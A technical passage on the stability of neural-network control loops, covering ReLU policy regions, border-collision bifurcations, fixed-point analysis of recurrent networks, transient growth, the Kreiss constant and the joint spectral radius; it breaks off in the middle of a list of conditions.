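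For |x| up to 2, the loop is exactly x' = 0.7x. Beyond 2, the action stays at its limit, and the loop on the positive side is x' = 1.2x − 1. A state that starts at x = 4 still moves towards zero, through 3.8 and 3.56. One that starts at x = 5 stays there, and one that starts at x = 6 grows. The region of attraction therefore extends to 5, and the distance to the first boundary, 2, is a safe but loose estimate of it here.

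A saturated action has zero derivative, so when every action is saturated, the closed-loop Jacobian A + BK reduces to A. In this example, the derivative outside the limits is 1.2. At x = 4, the snapshot spectral radius is above 1 even though the state is moving towards zero. The loop has a fixed point at x = 5, so the theorem applies there and correctly classifies it as unstable. A fixed point at which every action is saturated can be asymptotically stable only if the environment would be stable there under a constant action.

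Larger networks have smaller linear regions. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ReLU policies of 18 different shapes on four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a swimmer, and counted the region boundaries along the paths the bodies took. The density of boundaries was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, and depth made little difference. Training had a modest effect. In the HalfCheetah task, the number of crossings along the final policy's paths rose by about 50% over training. The region around each state in which the Jacobian is exact therefore tends to be smaller in a policy with more neurons, though neighbouring regions may have similar Jacobians.

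Policies with the same Jacobian at a fixed point may behave very differently far from it. In *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), a learned policy with the same piecewise-affine form as a one-layer ReLU network swings a hanging pendulum up and then balances it by applying different affine laws in different regions. The Jacobian at the upright position describes only the balancing law, so it does not show whether the policy can swing the pendulum up.

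### A fixed point on a boundary

If the fixed point lies on a boundary, F has one matrix for each side instead of a single Jacobian. This is normal for a ReLU network without offsets, since its first-layer boundaries all pass through the origin. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) therefore uses two gains to describe a ReLU controller for a single state variable.

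With one state variable, it is enough that both sides have a spectral radius below 1, because |x| then shrinks at every step whichever side x is on. With two variables this fails, and Simpson notes that researchers call the resulting cases "dangerous border-collision bifurcations". The following loop, with one ReLU neuron as its policy, is an example:

```
next x1 = -0.5 x1 + x2 + u
next x2 = -0.9 x1
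u = max(0, -x1)
```

The neuron is off when x1 is positive and on when x1 is negative. The two matrices are

```
off: | -0.5   1 |     on: | -1.5   1 |
     | -0.9   0 |         | -0.9   0 |
```

and both have spectral radius 0.949. Start at (−1, −0.154). The neuron is on for one step, which leads to (1.346, 0.9), and off for the next two, which lead to (0.227, −1.211) and then (−1.325, −0.204). That is the starting point again, 1.325 times as far out. After 30 steps, the state is about 17 times as far from the origin as it was. Since the loop has no offsets, a start a million times closer to the origin grows by the same factor, so the origin is unstable.

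Each matrix shrinks every vector in some norm, but the proof fails here because no single norm works for both.

Biases usually move the boundary off the fixed point. The theorem then applies again, but it may guarantee convergence only from a small region. If the policy becomes u = max(0, −x1 − δ) with a small positive δ, the origin lies inside the off region and is asymptotically stable, with spectral radius 0.949. Trajectories that start far from the origin compared with δ can still diverge as before. Halving δ halves the scale of every trajectory, so the region of attraction shrinks in proportion to δ while the spectral radius stays the same.

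Conversely, Simpson finds loops whose fixed point is asymptotically stable even though the matrix on each side expands areas and so has a spectral radius above 1. In other loops, almost every start converges but the fixed point is unstable, so simulations from random starts would miss the instability. According to Simpson, it is still an open question, even in two dimensions, how to tell from the two sets of eigenvalues whether an attractor exists nearby. But Simpson proves that if all trajectories of the piecewise-linear loop converge to the fixed point, then the fixed point of the full nonlinear loop is also stable, and nearby trajectories approach it at a geometric rate.

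### Reaching the neighbourhood first

A small certified neighbourhood is still useful if the policy reliably brings the state into it. Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) base a training method on this idea in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*. They observe that reinforcement learning tends to bring a system close to its target and then leave it oscillating there.

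Quartz and colleagues train a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and teach it to act as a linear controller near the target. Whenever the system comes within a set distance of the target, they record how it responds, first to zero action to estimate A and then to other actions to estimate B. They then compute the optimal gain matrix for this linear model and penalise the network when its Jacobian differs from that gain. After training, they subtract the network's output at the target from all its outputs, which makes the target a true fixed point, and replace the random policy with its average action.

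They prove that the method converges to a policy that makes the target asymptotically stable, under these assumptions:

- Small changes of state or action cause at most proportionally small changes in the next state.
- An optimal policy exists, and the reward it loses by starting away from the target is at most proportional to the squared distance.
- The network has smooth activation functions.
- The estimated gain comes arbitrarily close to the optimal one.
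- Soft actor-critic can find a network arbitrarily close to the optimal policy.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption, and Quartz and colleagues acknowledge that convergence of such algorithms with continuous states is an open problem. If the assumptions hold, a near-optimal policy brings every starting state in the domain into a small ball around the target, where the linearisation guarantees convergence.

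The written proof has an easily fixed error. It requires eigenvalues with negative real parts, which is the condition for continuous time, but the loop advances in steps. The trolley's eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 would fail that test. A more serious problem is that the proof takes a ball in which the linearisation is valid for the trained policy, then chooses a policy accurate enough to reach it. That different policy has a different ball, which can be arbitrarily small even when the Jacobian at the target is the same, as the loops 0.9x + cx² show. A bound on the loop's curvature that held for every policy along the way would close this gap.

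Quartz and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that can prove an inequality for every point of a region, to check a trained policy for an inverted pendulum in continuous time. The policy's network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons. From the linearised loop they obtained a quadratic function of the state that serves as a squared length, and the solver found a region around the target where the linear part outweighs the remainder. They then used reachability analysis to enlarge that region, proving that trajectories from a larger set must enter it. The solver scales too poorly for their cart-pole and quadrotor policies, whose networks have up to five hidden layers of 256 neurons, so they support convergence there with 50 simulated trajectories for each system.

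## Explaining recurrent networks through their fixed points

A recurrent network that classifies reviews has to carry information about the text from one word to the next in its hidden state h. To understand how such a network works, researchers look for fixed points, where h stops changing, and study the Jacobian there. The review article *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes linearising around selected states as the typical way to reverse-engineer recurrent networks.

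The matrix in this method is the Jacobian of the memory update with the input held fixed. Holding the input fixed is harmless for a review classifier, because its output does not affect the next word it reads, but for a policy it leaves out the feedback through the environment.

### Finding the points

Write one step of the network as h' = F(h, u), where u is the input. With u held at one value, often zero, F is an ordinary map from memory to memory. Half the squared speed of the memory is then

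q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) − h|²,

which is zero exactly at the fixed points. An optimiser starts from some state and adjusts h, leaving the network's weights alone, until q stops falling. Sussillo and Barak repeat this from many states that the network visits while doing its task. Running the network forwards would lead only to stable points, and running it backwards only to points that repel in every direction. Minimising q also finds saddles.

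One of their networks has 1,000 neurons and stores three bits. A pulse of +1 or −1 on an input line sets the matching bit, which the network must hold until another pulse changes it. With the input at zero, searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen are saddles with a single unstable direction, and the network settles into a different memory depending on which side of the saddle it starts. The other two have four unstable directions and no obvious function.

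The search can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak keep these points if the linear term outweighs both the leftover motion and the curvature. They illustrate the idea with a system in continuous time:

dx1/dt = x2 − (x1² + 1/4 + a), dx2/dt = x1 − x2.

For small positive a there is no fixed point, but q has a minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2). The matrix there has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper misprints the second as −√2). With a = 0.01, direct calculation shows that the state drifts past this slow point in roughly 60 time units and does not come back, even though an eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time suggests that the system can hold a value indefinitely. The slow point can therefore serve as memory for a task lasting five time units but not for one lasting a thousand.

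Studies use different criteria for deciding which points are slow enough to keep. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point when the squared speed is below 10⁻¹⁰, after searching from six starting states per rhythm. *JEDI* (2026), which compares a trained network's fixed points with those of a model inferred from its activity, uses a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for that network and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidates, a rule that returns 100 points even for a network with no slow region.

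### From eigenvalues to memory times

Near a fixed point, a deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes by that factor at every step. Setting |λ|^t equal to e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||,

the number of steps in which a shrinking deviation falls to 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. Close to 1, small errors matter a great deal: if the true eigenvalue is 0.998 and not 0.999, the memory lasts half as long.

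The eigenvectors show what information the network retains. The ordinary, or right, eigenvectors are the directions in which a deviation persists. Each has a matching left eigenvector, which determines how much of an incoming push goes into that direction. For the trolley at the origin, the slow direction is (5, −1) and its left eigenvector is (1, 1), so the lasting effect of a push depends on the change in position plus the change in velocity. A push that adds one unit to the position and subtracts one from the velocity has no component in the slow direction, and its effect halves at every step.

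In a network, the derivative of F with respect to the input converts a word into a change in the hidden state. The left eigenvector gives the amount of that change the network retains, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which the network stores it.

### A running score for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify text as positive or negative. They used three datasets: 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. For each architecture, they found about 500 approximate fixed points at zero input.

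Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, trained on Yelp reviews. Its fixed points lay along a curve, and the leading eigenvalue at each was close to 1. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end.

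Words such as "amazing" pushed the memory one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The leading left eigenvector separated positive from negative words, and the right eigenvector pointed along the curve. The network stored a running score as a position on a line attractor. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), with more than two classes the line becomes a simplex with one dimension fewer than the number of classes, so three classes give a triangle.

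Nearly all the networks used this mechanism, though a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. A running score cannot fully explain the Yelp network's behaviour, because it ignores word order and would score "not bad" incorrectly. The LSTM classified 95.05% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, against 93.37% for a simple classifier that only weighs which words occur. On IMDB, the simple classifier beat all four recurrent networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied the effects of context using a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had an eigenvalue near 1 for the running score, and other eigenvalues corresponded to the fading effects of the two modifiers.

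When an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the indirect method is inconclusive and the Hartman-Grobman theorem does not apply. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo cite that theorem as the method's theoretical support and acknowledge this gap, which they say has not caused major problems in practice. Evidence for a line attractor therefore has to come from tests on the network itself.

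### Replacing the network by its linear pieces

One way to test the linear approximations is to run them in place of the network and compare the results. Sussillo and Barak did this with a 100-neuron network that outputs the average of the last two input pulses. Its slow points form a plane, so it has two dimensions for storing the two values. They collected 2,000 slow points and, at each moment, applied the matrix for the nearest one. When a new pulse arrived, this linear version stored its value with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but moved the previous pulse's value into the older slot with an error of 0.074, eleven times as large.

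Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the linear version with the network one step at a time, restarting it from the network's true state at every word, and found an error of around 10%. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if the state changes only a little at each word, predicting no change would also give a small error.

The linear version did much worse when it had to process whole reviews, probably because its small errors accumulated. But a linear model trained directly on the task scored only about 3% below the LSTM, so the poor result came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself. The fixed points are more useful for explaining what the LSTM remembers than for reproducing its step-by-step behaviour.

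Smith and colleagues change how the network is trained so that the linear pieces fit it. A second, small network takes the current state and outputs a point around which to linearise. Training penalises points that are not fixed points, and any gap between the linear and nonlinear trajectories. On the three-bit task, with a 100-neuron network, the resulting linear system tracked whole trials with much less error than the standard method made in single steps.

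But co-training also changed the network it was meant to explain. An ordinarily trained network had stable points with saddles between them, much like the network of Sussillo and Barak. The co-trained network used eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The same change occurred when co-training started from the ordinary network's trained weights. On another task, in which the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, co-training left the fixed points largely unchanged.

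The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) states that networks trained on the same task share the same arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely. The three-bit result limits this claim, because two training objectives produced different arrangements for the same task.

### Inputs that change

A second kind of test is to disturb the network and check whether it responds as the explanation predicts. Sussillo and Barak varied the size of a pulse that flips one of the three bits. As they raised the size from 0 to 1, the network passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle mediates the switch.

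The input pulses were brief, so Sussillo and Barak could reasonably set the input to zero for the analysis. For a 200-neuron network that produces sine waves, they instead held the input constant at each of 51 levels, one per frequency. Each level had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, where the imaginary part of an unstable eigenvalue closely matched the desired frequency. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of time-varying inputs to future work.

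When the input changes at every step, the fixed point moves. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) measured this in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons that examines one image for 50 steps and chooses where to attend at each step. At 3,072 moments taken from 256 images, Hannagan froze everything except the neurons' current activity and applied the resulting map repeatedly. The map converged to a fixed point in 3,055 cases, with a median spectral radius of 0.15.

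The network never reaches the current fixed point, because the fixed point moves at the next step. On average, the network's activity was 5.9 units from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. In one step, the distance to the previous step's fixed point shrank to a median of 0.11 times its starting value, close to the 0.14 that the spectral radii predicted. Hannagan also pushed the activity in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, and the measured stretch matched the one computed from the Jacobian.

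The Jacobian's structure also failed to predict the order in which this network's neurons peak as waves of activity travel across them. That structure is strongly one-way, like a chain in which each link drives the next. If the waves ran down the chain, neurons further along it would peak later, but the rank correlation between position and peak time was −0.08. The Jacobian changes at every step, so no single chain applies to the whole run.

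The spectral radius of 0.15 also describes only part of the system, because the frozen quantities include parts of the state that the network updates as it runs: each neuron's recent history and a record of which neurons were active together. The record of joint activity hardly fades over the 50 steps, so the complete state can retain information far longer than 0.15 suggests. Hannagan also examined two smaller, 128-neuron versions, one trained on handwritten digits and one on small photographs, and found median spectral radii of 0.10 and 0.068. All three networks classify images, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

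### Agents that act on their surroundings

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained 14 simulated insects to find the source of a smell in shifting wind. Each agent had a recurrent network of 64 neurons that received the wind velocity and the odour concentration. The researchers analysed the five best agents and found no fixed points.

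In four of the five agents, the memory traced an almost repeating loop while the agent was lost and flying in spirals or zigzags, and a funnel-like shape while it was tracking the plume. Singh and colleagues conclude that methods based on fixed points do not apply to such structures. Li and colleagues later found cycles in the memory of their maze agents too.

For any constant input, their networks must have at least one fixed point. The tanh function keeps every neuron between −1 and 1, so the update maps a closed cube continuously into itself, and Brouwer's theorem applies. The fixed point may be unstable and far from any state the agent visits. A distant fixed point can still be informative, as in the sine-wave network, but this is not guaranteed.

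Singh and colleagues instead computed Jacobians at every step of six episodes, with the input set to zero, and converted the eigenvalues into time constants. Most of these time constants were about 12 steps (half a second) or less. Each agent's longest time constant was between 56 and 117 steps, and episodes lasted at most 300 steps.

These numbers are rough guides to memory. The formula for τ assumes that the same matrix applies at every step, but here the matrix changes each time. The real inputs were also not zero, and the matrix leaves out how a turn affects what the agent smells next. In a separate experiment, networks without recurrence, which received between 2 and 12 steps of past observations, tracked shifting plumes much better when they had a longer history, and the recurrent agents did better still. So longer memory does help in shifting wind, which gives some support to the general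 picture, but the experiment cannot confirm any particular time constant.

### Ranking neurons by controllability

Fixed-point explanations usually describe directions that involve many neurons at once. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, instead uses linearisation to rank individual neurons. Moon's networks are feedforward, meaning each input passes through the layers once, so the method needs no fixed point and can linearise at any input.

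Moon stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one vector h and computes two Jacobians. B holds the derivatives of h with respect to the input. C holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer, with zeros for the earlier layers. Control engineers use two matrices called Gramians to measure how easily inputs can move a state (controllability) and how strongly the state shows in the output (observability). The controllability Gramian W of a linear system h' = Ah + Bu satisfies

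W = A W Aᵀ + B Bᵀ.

A feedforward network has no recurrence, so A = 0 and W is BBᵀ. Its diagonal entries are each neuron's squared sensitivity to the input. The observability Gramian is likewise CᵀC. Moon multiplies the two Gramians, finds the eigenvectors of the product, and scores each neuron by its share in them, giving more weight to eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.

Moon tested this on two toy networks, one with four hidden neurons and one with six. In the smaller network, at the input 0.5, the four neurons scored 0.191, 0.020, 0.075 and 0.002, with the first neuron of the first layer scoring highest. In the larger network, moving from a moderate input to one where many neurons were nearly off reduced the leading singular value (the square root of the product's largest eigenvalue) from 0.198 to about 0.060. It also changed which neurons dominated, so a ranking holds only near the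 input where it was computed.

The scores also contain less information about the output than the two Gramians suggest. By direct calculation, the singular values are those of CB, the ordinary Jacobian from input to output. With a single input, as in the smaller network, the only relevant eigenvector is B itself, rescaled to length 1. The ranking then depends solely on how strongly each neuron responds to the input. A last-layer neuron would keep its place in the ranking even if its output weight were zero and it had no effect on the output, provided the other neurons still made the output respond.

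Moon calls the study preliminary and proposes the weakest directions as candidates for pruning, but does not test whether removing neurons changes the output.

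## Growth over several steps: powers of one matrix and products of many

The time constants in the previous section assume that the same matrix acts at every step. Even when it does, a spectral radius below 1 only means that deviations eventually shrink, and they may first grow to many times their original size. When the matrix changes from step to step, as it usually does along a moving trajectory, the spectral radii of the individual matrices may not correctly predict long-run growth or decay either.

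### One matrix, applied repeatedly

Take a loop with two state variables whose Jacobian at a fixed point is

```
M = | 0.9   10  |
    |  0    0.9 |
```

Both eigenvalues are 0.9. Each variable loses 10% of its value per step, but the first also gains ten times the value of the second. The deviation (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.9) after one step and (18, 0.81) after two. After k steps, the first variable is 10k × 0.9^(k−1). It rises to 38.7 at steps 9 and 10, then falls because 0.9^(k−1) shrinks faster than k grows. The deviation first becomes shorter than its initial length at step 63.

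This temporary amplification is called transient growth, and it occurs only in non-normal matrices. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its norm equals its spectral radius, so if the spectral radius is below 1, every deviation shrinks at every step. When two eigenvectors are nearly parallel, a short deviation can be the difference of two long components that almost cancel. If one component shrinks faster than the other, they stop cancelling and the deviation lengthens. The trolley's eigenvectors, (5, −1) and (1, −1), are 34 degrees apart, and its deviations grow by at most 18%, reaching that peak after two steps. M is the extreme case, in which the two eigenvectors coincide.

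The amount of growth depends on the units. Measuring the second variable in units a hundred times smaller makes its numbers a hundred times larger and changes the entry 10 to 0.1. No deviation then grows, although the motion is the same. In the original units, a small deviation in one quantity causes a large deviation in another, so the units should reflect how large a deviation in each quantity the system can tolerate.

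Transient growth also matters during training. Preiss and colleagues bound the variance of the gradient estimates that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, uses to improve a linear policy. The bound applies only when the closed-loop spectral radius is below 1, and it contains a separate constant for transient growth, raised to as much as the eighth power. In their simulations, the variance rose more slowly than the bound as the spectral radius approached 1, so the bound is probably pessimistic.

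### The Kreiss constant

The Kreiss constant measures how much transient growth a matrix allows. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, defines it as

K(A) = sup over |z| > 1 of (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖,

where z runs over all complex numbers outside the unit circle and "sup" means the least upper bound. The inverse of zI − A is large when z is close to an eigenvalue of A, or when a small change to A would turn z into one. For an n-by-n matrix, the Kreiss matrix theorem states that

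K(A) ≤ sup over k ≥ 0 of ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ e n K(A),

with e = 2.718. For M, direct calculation gives a Kreiss constant of about 25, so the largest amplification must lie between 25 and 136. The true value is 38.7.

The upper bound becomes less informative as the number of state variables grows. For the quadruped of Zhang and colleagues, which has 36, it would be 98 times the lower bound. Kreiss's original 1962 bound was far looser. Tadmor made it linear in n in 1981, according to *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026), and Spijker proved the present form ten years later.

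Mitchell also gives an equivalent definition in terms of errors in the matrix. Let ρ_ε be the largest spectral radius that can result from adding a matrix of norm at most ε to A. Then K(A) is the largest value of (ρ_ε − 1)/ε over all positive ε. Changing the zero in M to 0.004 gives eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.7, so the spectral radius exceeds 1 by 0.1, which is 25 times the change. A change of 0.001 is enough to bring the spectral radius to 1, so a small error in one entry of a measured Jacobian can change whether the system is judged stable.

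For a single small matrix, computing its powers and taking the largest norm is easier than computing the Kreiss constant. The Kreiss constant is more useful for showing how transient growth relates to sensitivity to errors. Before Mitchell's work, researchers often estimated it from plots. His algorithms compute it to any accuracy. The faster versions take work proportional to n⁴ on average, where n is the number of state variables, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 16.

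### Growth out of the linear range

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) names fluid mechanics and control theory among the fields where transient growth explains temporary instability. In a nonlinear loop the instability may be permanent, because the deviation can grow until the linear approximation no longer holds. For example, the loop

```
next x1 = 0.9 x1 + 10 x2
next x2 = 0.9 x2 + 0.01 x1²
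```

has the Jacobian M at the origin. From (0, 0.002), x1 rises to about 0.088 and then both variables return to zero. From (0, 0.003), the matrix predicts that x1 will peak at 0.116 and decay. In the actual loop, x1 reaches 0.132 at step 10 and both variables go on to grow without bound. The remainder, 0.01x1², is zero at the start. It becomes important only after the linear part has made x1 large, and it then feeds back into x2.

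Replacing the entry 10 with 0 would leave the spectral radius and the remainder unchanged, but the loop would then converge from every starting state. Amplification therefore shrinks the region in which a linear analysis is reliable, and the spectral radius does not show by how much.

### When the matrix changes

Along a moving trajectory, small deviations follow the time-varying linear approximation d(t+1) = J_t d(t), where J_t is the Jacobian at step t. After k steps, the deviation has been through the product J_{k−1}···J_1J_0, and the eigenvalues of a product can be very different from those of its factors. Two pairs of matrices show this:

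```
N1 = | 0  2 |   N2 = | 0  0 |   D1 = | 2   0  |   D2 = | 0.1  0 |
     | 0  0 |        | 2  0 |        | 0  0.1 |        |  0   2 |
```

N1 and N2 both have spectral radius 0, and applying either one twice sends every vector to zero. But alternating them can make a deviation grow, because each matrix moves it into the direction that the other stretches. N1 takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), and N2 takes (2, 0) to (0, 4), so the deviation quadruples every two steps. D1 and D2 both have spectral radius 2, but one step of each multiplies every deviation by 0.2, because each matrix shrinks the direction that the other stretches.

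A simple neural policy can produce the first effect. In the earlier loop with one ReLU neuron, the "on" and "off" matrices both have spectral radius below 1, but repeating the sequence on, off, off makes a deviation grow.

The eigenvalues at single steps do constrain a product through its determinant. The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. For example, if every eigenvalue at every step has absolute value at least 1.1, volumes grow at every step, so at least some deviations must grow too. D1 and D2 have eigenvalues 2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.2, so volumes shrink and this argument does not apply.

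### A rotating matrix in continuous time

The best-known examples are in continuous time, where stability of a fixed matrix requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. Castañeda and Robledo (2018), in *A Spectral Dichotomy Version of the Nonautonomous Markus-Yamabe Conjecture*, recall one by Markus and Yamabe, dx/dt = A(t)x with

```
A(t) = | -1 + 1.5 cos²t          1 - 1.5 cos t sin t |
       | -1 - 1.5 cos t sin t   -1 + 1.5 sin²t       |
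```

(The paper prints the upper right entry with both of its signs reversed.) At every moment, the eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/4, with real part −0.25. One solution is nevertheless

x(t) = e^(t/2) (cos t, −sin t),

which circles the origin clockwise and is about 23 times as far away after each turn.

Josić and Rosenbaum, in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*, explain the geometry behind such examples. At time 0 the matrix is

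```
B = | 0.5   1 |
    | -1   -1 |
```

A deviation along the first axis initially grows at a rate of 0.5. If the matrix stayed fixed at B, the deviation would turn into directions where it shrinks, with a net decrease over each turn. But A(t) is B in a frame that rotates clockwise by one radian per unit of time. The deviation turns at the same speed, so it always points in a direction in which it grows. In the rotating frame, the system has a constant matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 and −1, and these eigenvalues do determine its stability.

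Their method also gives the rotation speeds that cause the instability. For this B, direct calculation shows that solutions grow if the frame turns clockwise at between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time. At slower speeds, the matrix rotates too slowly to keep the deviation in the outward direction. At faster speeds, the matrix rotates ahead of the deviation, and growth and shrinkage average out. The eigenvalues of A(t) are the same at all these speeds.

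Josić and Rosenbaum describe two more examples. In one, by Vinograd, the eigenvalues are −1 and −10 at all times, but a solution grows like e^(2t). In the other, by Wu, the eigenvalues are 2 and −13, but every solution decays. They also show how to convert the first kind of example into a discrete loop. If one records the state at short, regular intervals, the matrices that connect successive recordings all have spectral radius below 1, but their products grow without bound.

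### The joint spectral radius

If the order of the matrices is unknown, the joint spectral radius describes the worst case. It is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of matrices from a given set can produce. Formally, it is the limit, as k tends to infinity, of the k-th root of the largest norm among all products of k matrices from the set, in any order and with repeats allowed. For a set of one matrix, it equals the ordinary spectral radius.

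Rota and Strang introduced the quantity in 1960, as Cicone (2015), in *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius*, recounts. For a bounded set, all products shrink to zero as they get longer exactly when the joint spectral radius is below 1. Cicone also gives bounds that hold for every length k:

- The k-th root of the largest spectral radius among products of length k is at most the joint spectral radius.
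- The k-th root of the largest norm among those products is at least the joint spectral radius.

Considering N1 and N2 individually shows only that their joint spectral radius lies between 0 and 2. The product N2N1 has spectral radius 4. Because it covers two steps, the lower bound rises to the square root of 4, which is 2, so the joint spectral radius is exactly 2. For the ReLU loop, the three-step product gives a lower bound of 1.098, compared with 0.949 for each matrix alone.

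For some sets of matrices, the joint spectral radius equals the largest spectral radius of any single matrix in the set, so no product has a higher growth rate per step than that matrix. Cicone lists sets whose matrices are all symmetric, all normal or all upper triangular, and sets whose matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The Jacobians of a trained loop generally have none of these properties.

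Tightening the bounds takes a lot of computation, since two matrices already have more than a million products of length 20. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every pair of rational matrices whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1. The difficulty is that the radius may be exactly 1. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) notes that the radius can be approximated to any precision, so if it is not exactly 1, a good enough approximation will show whether it is above or below. But one cannot know in advance how good the approximation has to be. Cicone adds that even approximating the radius is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in all cases.

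There is also no limit to how large a certificate of stability may need to be. A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that falls at every step, like the squared length xᵀPx in the section on fixed points. Finding one that works for every matrix in a set proves that all products of those matrices decay. Ahmadi and Jungers (2015) show that for any number d, some stable pairs of matrices have no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree d or less, and the same holds for functions made of up to d quadratic pieces. A failed search for a certificate therefore does not show that a loop is unstable.

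A joint spectral radius above 1 does not show that the loop's products grow either, because it covers orders of the matrices that the loop may never produce. D1 and D2 have a joint spectral radius of 2, reached by repeating either one forever, but alternating them shrinks every vector over time. The lower spectral radius is the slowest long-run growth rate per step that any order can give, here 0.45. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025) notes that when the lower value is below 1 and the joint value is above 1, some sequences of products vanish and others are unbounded. In a policy's closed loop, the visited states determine which sequence occurs.

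### Periodic sequences and Floquet multipliers

If the loop follows a cycle of p states, the order is known and the question becomes much easier. The product

Φ = J_{p−1}···J_1J_0

maps a deviation at the start of one period to the deviation at the start of the next. Its eigenvalues are the Floquet multipliers of the cycle. By Lyapunov's indirect method, with Φ as the Jacobian, nearby trajectories converge to the cycle if all the multipliers are below 1 in absolute value, and the cycle is unstable if any is above 1. The p-th root of the largest absolute value is the long-run growth factor per step.

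The alternating pair N1 and N2 has Floquet multipliers 4 and 0, and for the pair D1 and D2 both multipliers are 0.2. The eigenvalues that Zhang and colleagues compute for a full stride of their walking robot are also Floquet multipliers. Li and Maulik apply Floquet analysis and the Kreiss constant to the matrices that SALSA-RL learns.

The multipliers do not depend on the starting state in the cycle, but they do not measure growth within a period. Between D1 and D2, for example, the deviation (1, 0) doubles before it shrinks. In continuous time, a cycle in a system without an external clock always has one multiplier of exactly 1, because a deviation along the cycle only shifts the system in time, and that shift persists. Convergence to the cycle then depends on the other multipliers.

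### How slow is slow enough

The rotating matrix became harmless when it turned slowly, and this holds more generally. Benner and Heiland's result for state-dependent factorisations, described earlier, is of this kind. Hill and Ilchmann (2009), in *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems*, prove a version for discrete time with explicit constants. They consider a sequence of matrices A_0, A_1, A_2 and so on that satisfies two conditions for all n and m:

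- ‖A_nᵐ‖ ≤ K e^(−ωm), so the powers of each matrix decay at rate ω after growing by a factor of at most K.
- ‖A_n − A_m‖ ≤ L|n − m|, so the matrix changes by at most L per step.

With β = √(K L e^ω), all deviations decay exponentially if

ω > min{ln(1 + β), β√(ln 2), ln K}.

The last option, ω > ln K, covers the case where every matrix has norm below 1, so the speed of change does not matter. Otherwise L must be small, and its limit depends strongly on K. The trolley's matrix at the origin satisfies the first condition with e^(−ω) = 0.9 and K = 1.80. If every matrix in a sequence shares these constants, the criterion allows a change of up to 0.008 per step. For matrices whose powers grow and decay like those of M, the best choice of constants allows only about 0.00006. The snapshot spectral radius is 0.9 in both cases, but the permitted change per step differs by a factor of about 140.

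The first condition is therefore much stronger than a spectral radius below 1 at every step. Hill and Ilchmann show the difference with another rotating matrix in continuous time. In one case, both eigenvalues are always −0.05 and the matrix takes about 628 time units to turn once, yet some solutions grow at a rate of nearly 0.05. For any rotation speed, however slow, there is a stable matrix that becomes unstable when rotated at that speed.

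The criterion is also conservative. For the matrix of Markus and Yamabe, the continuous-time version guarantees stability only for rotation speeds up to 0.023, although the true limit for clockwise rotation is 0.29. A policy's Jacobian can easily change too fast for the theorem to apply. When the trolley starts at rest at p = 20, its neuron leaves saturation within four steps, and the matrix changes by 0.57 in norm. The trolley still returns to the origin, but the theorem cannot be used to prove that it does.

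### A tube around a trajectory

When one can compute the products themselves, slow variation is unnecessary. What remains is to get from the linear approximation back to the nonlinear loop. Let J_t be the Jacobians along a trajectory and d(t) the deviation of a second trajectory from it, so that

d(t+1) = J_t d(t) + r_t,

where r_t is the remainder. Suppose that there are constants K ≥ 1, q < 1, c and R for which two conditions hold:

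1. The product of the Jacobians from step s to step t − 1 has norm at most K q^(t−s), for every s and every later t.
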